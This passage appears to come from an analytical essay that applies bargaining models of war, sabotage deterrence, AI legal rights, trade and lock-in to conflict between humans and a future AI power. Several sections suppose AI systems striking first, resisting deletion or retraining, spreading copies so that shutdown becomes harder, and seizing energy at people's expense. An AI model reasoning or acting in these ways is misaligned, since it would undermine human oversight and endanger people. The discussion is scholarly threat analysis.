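Both sides lose from the war in the first case. If the AI side promised humans 0.30 in the second round, peace would be worth 1.30 to humans, and the AI side would keep 0.70 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. But once the AI side had become stronger, it could offer only 0.16 and humans would have to accept. Nobody could enforce the promise, so humans would have no reason to believe it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A preventive war is an attack by a declining power to stop such a shift in power.

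States have sometimes attacked a rival before it could grow stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to become too strong. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was completing a railway that would let it move troops east much faster.

Goldstein expects large shifts in power between humans and AI systems because models tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew, though all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. AI systems that improved AI could speed up the shift. A fast shift is especially dangerous because it leaves the declining side little time to find allies or build strength. According to Goldstein, Fearon later argued that rational rivals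 may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts gradually.

Sudden shifts seem more likely in cyberwarfare than in weapons production. An AI power that had to build factories would probably need years to change the odds this much, and governments could renegotiate as it grew, but new software for disabling air defences might do so in weeks.

Some deals would shift power between the two sides. Israel and Syria faced this problem over the Golan Heights, because whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage. Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would have the same problem with self-improvement and off-switches. If humans let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems would be in a stronger position to demand more. If AI systems accepted an off-switch, humans could use it to enforce any later demand.

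The AI side might also attack first. In the example it would normally prefer to wait, because its chance of winning is only 20 per cent now but 80 per cent later. But if it expected humans to attack anyway, it would gain by striking first as long as surprise improved its odds. Rendall and colleagues describe the same danger, in which humans might fear that AI was about to gain the advantage, AI might expect humans to shut it down, and both could have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

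### Keeping a war limited

Once a war has started, both sides usually gain by limiting it. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other but did not attack each other's territory. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a simple game. Each cell shows the first side's payoff, followed by the other side's.

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
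|---|---|---|
| First side fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| First side fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so each wants to match what it expects from the other. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Two sides that wanted a limited war could therefore end up in a total one.

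The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that enemies keep a war limited by using focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides without discussion. If two people are offered a prize for independently choosing the same positive whole number, they will usually choose 1. In war, a focal point can be a coastline, a border or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. A limit works best if it protects both sides, as when an army spares enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

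Humans and AI systems might share few limits of this kind. If any AI system could fight, there would be no AI civilians, so humans could not offer to spare them in return for the safety of human civilians. An AI system with backup copies might also lose little in an attack on one machine. AI systems might have no cities or borders, and their data centres might be inside human cities, where humans could not bomb them without killing their own people. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons might also matter less to AI systems spread over many countries.

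This argument applies best to scattered software. A materially independent AI power would have power stations, chip plants and robot factories, and losing them would harm it. Humans also need electricity, so a rule against attacking power stations might protect both sides. But neither side could be sure the other recognised this rule, and they would have no earlier war to learn from. Goldstein's case for a higher risk of total war is therefore fairly strong for a first conflict and weaker for later ones.

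### Deterrence by sabotage

Human states might also fight one another over AI before any AI power exists. A state that expects a rival to gain a large lead in AI has the same problem as the humans in the two-round example. Soon after February 2025, the philosopher Bertrand Russell's old proposal of a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union became part of a debate about data centres.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Russell's proposal and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme as evidence of what leaders will consider when a rival is about to become much stronger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),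 after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker can expect a devastating reply. Rivals would have reason to interfere with a state's AI project whether or not it went well, because success could let that state dominate the others and a loss of control could endanger everyone.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. The state would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Next, it would openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then missile strikes on data centres. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

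Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can reliably defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. Any state that tried to monopolise advanced AI would therefore have to expect sabotage, even without a treaty.

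The two-round example shows why a state might prefer sabotage to war. War was worth 1.28 to the declining side, and peace at most 1.16. If sabotage kept the declining side's later chance of winning at 0.8, the second round would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the total could reach 1.64. Sabotage would then be better than war if its chance of success were above one in four. This assumes that sabotage requires no resources and that the rival does not retaliate, and the second assumption is doubtful.

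To reduce the danger of retaliation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war. They want large data centres built far from cities. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from servers that run ordinary chatbots. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

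Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, in a building that may look like any other data centre, whereas a missile launch is a clear event. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this kind of deterrence fails if the important decision-makers have not heard of the threat or do not take it seriously. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will reduce the computing power a project needs and make it easier to hide.

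A long stand-off could make AI systems more dangerous. Each state would want systems that strongly favoured it and could monitor its rivals, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that this might encourage the systems to seek power. The paper accepts that an unrestricted race would also increase the risk of escalation, so its objections do not show that sabotage would be worse than a race.

It is also unclear whether states would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a project, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Many leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI improving extremely fast. Taiwan's chip industry adds to the danger,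 because the island is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

Sabotage could also stop an AI power before it became strong, because the AI power would depend on the same kind of data centres. But a government that feared rival states more than its own AI systems might defend those systems from attack. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI system could send copies of itself to weaker governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Each government that accepted would make it harder for the others to shut the system down.

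### What a race would add

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI systems, in which case neither country would win.

A race could make war more likely even if neither government planned an attack. Advanced AI might help one side find the other's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a working missile defence. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might fire early in a crisis. Fearon, whose model Goldstein uses, thinks states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear could be dangerous even if it was unjustified. States that were falling behind might also let AI systems decide whether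 to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead in AI and then use part of that lead to make AI safer. This plan assumes that China would not attack while the lead was growing, which is when the power-shift argument predicts an attack. It also assumes that the American government would slow down for safety once it was ahead.

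According to Rendall and colleagues, it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence, although it might start if it believed that the United States was. They recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its systems. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But even if countries shared safety research, they would still fear a rival that kept full control of its AI.

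### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made it easy to do so. The paper calls such a threat "trampling". It argues only that rivals might fear a decisive strategic advantage enough to start a preventive war, not that such an advantage is possible.

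Partial reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking. Suppose a rival thinks that domination by the United States would be ten times as bad for it as a preventive war. In Patell and Guest's model, it then gains by attacking only if it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. If it thinks the United States has a 30 per cent chance of getting a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance of abusing that advantage if it got one, the risk of domination is 15 per cent and the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, the risk falls to 9 per cent and the rival does not attack.

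Promises alone are unlikely to have this effect, since a state that planned to dominate others would make them too. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which an honest state would be more willing to send than a dishonest one. Patell and Guest consider four types.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its promise | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
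| Sunk cost, such as money spent on safeguards | Immediately, whatever it does later | A state that planned to dominate would pay too |
| Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of safeguards | Later, whatever it does | The same |
| Reducible cost, such as assets that a third party holds | Immediately, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its promise | The assets may be worth less than domination |

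A leader that wants to dominate others will keep a promise of restraint only if the penalty for breaking it at least equals what the leader would gain from domination. Such a penalty is hard to arrange, because AI might make the leader so rich that today's largest penalties would seem small. The leader's intentions could also change. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or find an overwhelming advantage too tempting to ignore.

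Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone. The United States could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but rivals would have to check that nobody could modify these weapons or set them off without a real attack, and that the United States had no others. More ordinary measures include giving Congress more control over the use of force and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure rivals who were already unsure about American power and intentions.

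The firmest guarantee a government could give other states would be AI systems that always refused to help dominate another country. To be fully convincing, the systems would have to refuse even orders from the president and Congress, and it would have to be impossible to retrain or replace them. No person or state could then overrule them on this subject, so a government that did this to avoid war would have gone a long way towards creating AI-held power.

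An AI power would find it even harder to reassure humans, because they would have to trust models that did not exist yet. Data centres on human land could serve as a guarantee of good behaviour, like the chips in Patell and Guest's proposal. But if humans could seize enough data centres to enforce a deal, they could also overrule the AI side, which would no longer hold power of its own.

### Where the bargaining model breaks down

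Goldstein's model is most useful when both sides could do each other serious harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state to build superintelligence could defeat everyone else quickly and easily. Some other experts expect people to lose control of superintelligence, and others expect AI to replace much human work without letting anyone overpower all rivals. Only this last view clearly preserves the rough balance that the model needs.

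Suppose one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the pot. A bargaining range still exists, but the weaker side can get no more than about 2 per cent of the pot, which might be little better for it than defeat. If the two sides' estimates of the odds differ by slightly more than one percentage point, there can be no deal that both would accept.

The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Human states don't form one political body, and AI systems might not either. Some governments might ally with AI systems against other governments, and some groups of AI systems might ally with humans against rival groups. A deal between one government and one group of AI systems would not bind the rest. There might still be an agreement that all of them could accept, but it would be much harder to find and enforce than one between two sides.

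Goldstein assumes both sides act rationally, and he calls the result a worst case because war could start even if neither side made a mistake. Real leaders make mistakes and have interests of their own. He suggests a government might attack AI systems to distract voters from unemployment, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract from problems at home. AI systems might also force people to make decisions faster than they can check them.

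Finally, the model assumes that both sides want things they can divide. Humans and AI systems could share electricity or land in many proportions. If either side wanted the other to stop existing, no division would satisfy both.

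## Could trade, legal rights or a territory keep the peace?

A promise not to attack is hard to believe when no court could punish the side that broke it. One way round this is to rely on much smaller promises that ordinary courts can enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that governments should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the bargaining model of war to AI. They want these rights mainly to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

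### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may change or delete it at will. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI system that could plan ahead would know this and have a reason to resist. It would also expect the police and the army to side with the company, so a conflict with one company could grow to involve everyone.

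Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AI systems attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. The AI side's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
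| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that copies of a model might escape by cooperating. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

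The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack brings greater gains than peace. It also leaves out bargaining, so it looks much bleaker than the model of war Goldstein uses elsewhere, in which a deal is usually possible. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right makes obedience worth 1,500 to AI systems while humans exploit them, and leaves humans with 3,500. AI systems would then prefer obeying to fighting, which is worth only 1,000 to them. But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share. AI systems would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AI systems to ignoring them, so no division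 could satisfy both. Humans would also always be tempted to withdraw the right, since everything it gives to AI systems comes out of the human share.

### From one big game to many small trades

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. Without a court, the buyer would rather take the goods without paying, and the seller would rather take the money without delivering, so neither risks the deal. If each can sue the other for breach, both do better by keeping their word.

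Humans and AI systems could trade in the same way. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate the computing time. And it would need the right to sue for damage, or a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing. Companies already have all three rights.

Courts couldn't enforce a promise between the two sides never to attack each other, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But they could enforce a smaller contract, such as one for a single vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned just over 5,000 units, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

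This calculation is too generous to peace. The model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade, but a real attacker would keep its earlier profits. What should matter to it is the trade still to come. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round is worth a fraction r less than the one before, the total value of trading forever is

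3 ÷ r

This exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent per round. If r is 1 per cent, endless trade is worth only 300. At the 0.06 per cent limit, future gains lose about 20 per cent of their value each year if there is one trade a day, but less than 1 per cent if there is one a month. The discount also has to cover the risk that trade will stop, for example because a new government cancels the rights or AI systems no longer need anything that people sell.

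The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger gains from trade would relax the limit. Even then, rights would not make peace certain, because attacking is still the best reply for a side that expects the other to attack. Suppose lasting cooperation is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. A side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If cooperation is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

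For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could make weak systems work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly signal that people intended to cooperate. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that early rights could be reversed, because people would probably override them if AI systems did something frightening. AI systems could read that reassurance too, which makes the promise of cooperation less convincing.

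### Rights that the proposal leaves out

Humans would probably be less safe if AI systems had three rights that many people take for granted: self-improvement, privacy and reproduction. Self-improvement could shift power so quickly that neither side trusted existing deals. Privacy would let AI systems develop new abilities in secret, making it harder to judge who would win a war. Reproduction could let AI copies outnumber humans, and the copies might coordinate so well that they no longer needed to keep their bargains with humans.

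Salib and Goldstein are undecided about political rights such as voting. Without a vote, AI systems could not stop a government from taxing away everything they earned. But foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship own property in countries where they cannot vote, and governments rarely tax away everything they earn, because the government would lose the benefits of their business.

AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine them. The article suggests requiring them to report how they use their computing power, and forbidding them to buy weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight. A rich AI system might get round such rules by paying a human-owned laboratory to do the research for it, so regulators would also have to watch the system's customers and suppliers.

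Owning property could help AI systems become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to systems that people can easily control, or to systems so strong that they have nothing to fear or gain from people. For systems between these extremes, they expect war if the systems have no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

This reply depends heavily on how likely war would be without rights. If war were certain and humans had an even chance of losing, the risk of defeat would be 50 per cent, and almost any delay would be welcome. If the chance of war without rights were only 20 per cent, the risk of defeat would be 10 per cent. If rights then cut the chance of war to 12 per cent but let AI systems grow until humans had a 90 per cent chance of losing, the risk of defeat would rise slightly, to 10.8 per cent.

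### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something the other wants. People could sell land, minerals and computers at first, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this would work only until AI systems had bought what they needed. After that, peace would depend on AI systems still wanting human labour.

They expect human labour to keep some value because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, so that it could spend all its computing power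 on primes.

Trade could keep the peace only if people do not use up whatever the AI system is short of. A system short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, who can live without them. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would remove the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. Even then, the system would need land for its factories, and people need land too.

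Trade can benefit both sides and still leave people with wages they can't live on. An AI-run company would not pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have a robot do it equally well. Suppose an hour of a robot's work costs $2 in electricity and wear. If the chips that control the robot could otherwise do work worth $50 an hour, a person could earn up to $52 an hour for the same work. If a boom in chip production cut the value of that computing time to 50 cents an hour, the most a person could earn would be $2.50. Someone who needed $5 an hour for food and housing could still find work that benefited an employer, but could not live on the pay.

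Horses are a discouraging precedent for relying on trade. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Yudkowsky, arguing in 2024 against relying on comparative advantage, pointed out that the principle does not save horses from slaughter. Unlike horses, people own property, so they could live on rents and dividends after their wages had collapsed, but only if AI systems respected that property when they no longer needed human work.

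### Whether trading beats taking

The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade. An AI power could also compare trade with conquest. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year and the AI side has 40 of them. Trade raises its income by 10 per cent, to 44. If it fights, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything, and the war destroys 20 per cent:

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72

War is worth much more to the AI side than trade. If its chance of winning were only 50 per cent, however, war would be worth 40, and the AI side would prefer to trade. It would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 55 per cent.

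If the AI side already has 80 units, trade gives it 88, while even certain victory would give it only 80. Peace in this example is safer when people own less, because there is less to take from them. But if war destroyed only 5 per cent, this protection would disappear, because certain victory would give the AI side 95 units, more than the 88 from trade.

Salib and Goldstein think only an extremely powerful AI system could wage war with few losses, because it would have to win at almost no risk and stop people from destroying what it wanted to capture. People could therefore protect themselves by ensuring that an attacker would lose a lot even if it won. One suggestion is a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. This might harm AI systems far more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler chips. But a false alarm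 could do enormous damage, and AI systems would have good reason to disable the device first.

The article also cites evidence that trade reduces violence among people. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have had less religious violence. Saumitra Jha, who studied these cities, thought it mattered that Muslim merchants had overseas trading networks that Hindus could neither copy nor seize. AI systems might be able to copy or seize most of what people offer. Trade also doesn't always prevent war: Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

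### Treaties with a stronger partner

Critics compare humans who would rely on contracts with AI systems to the Indigenous peoples who signed treaties with colonial powers. The comparison is uncomfortable because many of these peoples had something valuable to sell. In North America, Europeans depended on Indigenous trappers and traders for furs, and both sides gained for long periods. Relations became much worse where settlers wanted the land more than the trade.

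The United States ratified more than 350 treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. In 1868 the Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and three years later Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. The courts of the country that took the land did eventually recognise the wrong, but a century too late to protect the Sioux.

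Salib and Goldstein argue that being the stronger partner does not in itself make conquest worthwhile. Conquest would have to bring more than continued trade, and people can influence whether it does by investing in defence and in skills that AI systems lack. If AI systems became so strong that neither the resources needed for conquest nor the loss of trade could restrain them, they say, withholding rights would not save people either. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that denying rights would be enough, but it does little to show that granting them would keep protecting people as the balance of power changed.

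One of the article's own examples suggests that the prospect of losing trade may not prevent expropriation. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal because they might be unable to collect a debt if a partner was arrested. This hurt Portugal as a whole, but the Inquisition had considerable independence and used the confiscated wealth to find more victims. A few groups of AI systems might likewise seize human property even if AI systems as a whole would gain more from trade.

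The comparison with colonial treaties also applies in the other direction, because AI systems would at first be the weaker side and would have to trust people not to break contracts, even when people could easily do so. If people kept those contracts, AI systems might learn that the law was reliable. But the agreement would also have to last after AI systems became the stronger side.

### People who speak one word every three months

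A thought experiment shows how far a difference in speed alone could weaken legal protection. In it, a group of people live in an ordinary city but are so slow that they speak about one word every three months. Normal speech takes about 0.4 seconds per word, so everyone else is roughly 20 million times as fast. The slow people own houses, and they can vote and make contracts.

The slow people might be as intelligent as anyone else and have excellent legal rights, but they could not use those rights without help. If a stranger moved into a slow person's house, the ten seconds the owner needed to notice and object would last about six years for everyone else. A minute spent marking a ballot would last 38 years, and an hour spent reading a contract before signing it would last more than 2,000.

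Amodei imagines much less extreme AI systems, which run at 10 to 100 times human speed. To the fastest of them, a person would seem to speak one word every 40 seconds. That person could still follow events and object to some of them. Salib and Goldstein briefly consider systems that might think trillions of times as fast as people, and count them among those too powerful for their proposal to restrain.

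People dealing with much faster AI systems could keep their property only if someone fast enough defended it for them. Guardians do this for children and for patients in comas, and answer to a court if they abuse their position. Here the guardians would almost certainly have to be AI systems themselves, so the contracts would be only as reliable as the guardians were loyal. Ensuring that loyalty is the same alignment problem that legal rights were supposed to make less urgent.

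AI systems might enforce human property rights for their own benefit. Hanson has argued that they would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing one group could make everyone else's property less secure. This gives some reason for hope, especially if people and AI systems hold shares in the same companies. But societies have often protected the property of some groups and not others. The US government, for example, secured settlers' titles to their farms but took the Black Hills from the Lakota.

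### A territory, a government and a list of targets

Goldstein makes other proposals for preventing or limiting war, and some would give AI systems much more than private rights. For each proposal, the table lists the danger it addresses and how it could help a rival power develop.

| Proposal | Cause of war it addresses | How it could strengthen a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A physical territory, such as Antarctica | Missing focal points: a border would give both sides a clear limit | AI systems would have a secure base outside human states |
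| A democratic AI state | Disputes between unlike governments, since democracies almost never fight one another | AI systems would have common institutions and perhaps taxes and an army |
| Citizenship in existing states | Grievances like those behind ethnic conflict, and the formation of a separate AI side | AI citizens could outvote people or gain control of the government |
| Published lists that match human cities to computing clusters | Missing focal points: each side would know the price of an attack | AI systems would gain recognition as an equal military power |

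Antarctica has no cities, so a war there would endanger few people, and the cold would help cool computers. But it has no electricity grid or chip factories, and ships and aircraft would have to bring in almost everything. Human navies could blockade it, so AI systems might prefer to stay in data centres that governments were afraid to bomb. If they did build a self-sufficient industry in Antarctica with human help, they would have met the hardest requirement for statehood. Governments would also have to replace the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes.

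Democracy might do less to prevent war between humans and AI systems than it does among humans. One common explanation for peace between democracies is that voters suffer in a war and can remove the leaders who start it. AI voters with backup copies might have little to fear from a war, and so little reason to remove those leaders.

Citizenship is risky because AI voters could multiply by copying themselves. If a country gave the vote to 50 million AI systems and their number grew fivefold in a year, it would have 250 million AI voters, about as many as the United States has eligible voters. A government could limit copying or give AI systems only some of a citizen's rights. Goldstein hopes that AI systems with a strong national identity would side with their own country rather than with other AI systems. This might make a united AI power less likely, but it would also give each government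 a more loyal AI workforce to use against its human rivals.

The idea for the lists comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed something similar for nuclear war in 1955. An AI power would know in advance which computing cluster it would lose if it destroyed a particular city. The threat would be weak if the AI power could move its software before the cluster was attacked. The AI power would also need enough large clusters to match the cities, so a list would be most useful once it had a great deal to lose.

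Goldstein also suggests ways to prevent AI systems from forming a state at all. Developers could build systems that think in very different ways, so that they struggle to coordinate. He cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty, as long as the mob cannot organise. Strong countries could also promise to intervene if AI systems rebelled in a weak one.

Keeping AI systems divided conflicts with giving them a territory and a government. A divided group of AI systems is less able to start a major war, but also less able to sign a peace treaty and make all its members obey it. Before an AI power exists, keeping AI systems divided leaves humans with more control. If such a power is already too strong to remove, a border and a government to negotiate with become more attractive.

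### Legal personhood in 2026

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would require some form of legal personhood for AI systems, which currently have no rights or duties of their own.

Lawmakers have mostly moved against giving AI systems legal rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", mainly so that someone could be held liable for the damage they caused. Critics said this would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed legal personality for AI systems. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that exclude AI from legal personhood, and legislators in Ohio and Oklahoma have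 since proposed similar bans. The Ohio bill would also forbid AI systems to own property or manage companies, which would rule out most of what Salib and Goldstein recommend.

In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, without recommending it. In December 2025 Yoshua Bengio argued that people must remain able to switch off the most advanced systems, so granting them legal status would be like giving citizenship to hostile aliens. Salib and Goldstein also worry about these systems, but think an unlimited right to switch them off could help start a war.

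A ban on personhood may not keep AI systems out of the economy. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law could let software control a business with no human owners. A person would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that tied its decisions to the software, and then leave. The company would be a legal person, so it could sign contracts and own data centres. Courts have not settled whether this would work. If it did, a law that only denied personhood to AI would not prevent it, but a ban on AI management like the one in the Ohio bill might.

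## What would such a civilisation mean for the very long run?

Any peace between people and an AI power would have to outlast everyone who arranged it, and human political orders have a poor record of lasting. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Some researchers think AI could keep a political order going for millions of years. If so, the terms on which that order began would matter far more than those of any past treaty or conquest.

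An AI civilisation could become a singleton, a power with no equal or superior. It could also be one of several powers that cannot conquer one another, or one of many competitors that keep rising and falling.

| Order | What would have to hold for it to last | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | It stays far stronger than any rival, and its own enforcers stay loyal | A split, a rebellion, or a stronger civilisation from elsewhere |
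| Lasting balance | Holding territory stays much easier than taking it, or the powers can enforce a treaty | A new weapon, or one power that grows much faster |
| Open competition | Nobody can stop new rivals from appearing | One competitor wins outright, or the competitors agree to stop |

Open competition looks the least durable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will hardly ever leave, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per year, competition has about an even chance of ending within 700 years, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But this holds only if such stable states exist, and there is no clear example in human history so far.

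Balances of power have also been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found a way past them. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that defenders' advantage might become permanent in space. If defenders could always hold a star system, whoever claimed it first could keep it, and the balance of power would depend heavily on who was strong when settlement began.

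A treaty might preserve a balance too. Two powers could jointly build an AI system whose goal was to uphold the treaty, and make every military robot on both sides obey it. In the two-round bargaining example, humans attacked because nobody could enforce the AI side's promise to be generous later. A joint enforcer could solve that problem. However, both sides would need to check the system's goals by examining its weights, which engineers can't yet do reliably. People might also need AI systems to do the checking.

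### How a singleton could keep its values

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once events have greatly narrowed how it might turn out in the long run. They assume that AI of roughly human ability exists and that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily.

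The institution would first need an exact record of its values. Laws and scriptures preserve only part of what their writers thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that modern technology has created. The institution could instead store a complete AI mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, including many difficult cases. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

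Computers sometimes corrupt what they store, but spare copies can correct the errors. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. The institution keeps three copies, and once a year it resets every digit to the majority value. A digit then goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003, or 3 in a million

With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. More efficient codes give similar protection with much less extra storage. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy there, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

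Global natural disasters are rare. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, an institution would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. AI systems should do better, because diseases can't infect them and they could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

The institution would then need enforcers that stayed loyal. AI enforcers would remove the threat of a coup by human troops. AI systems also would not age, so they would face no succession crisis. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ending ageing might not be enough, though. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay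 in power only four years longer, presumably because something else usually removes him first.

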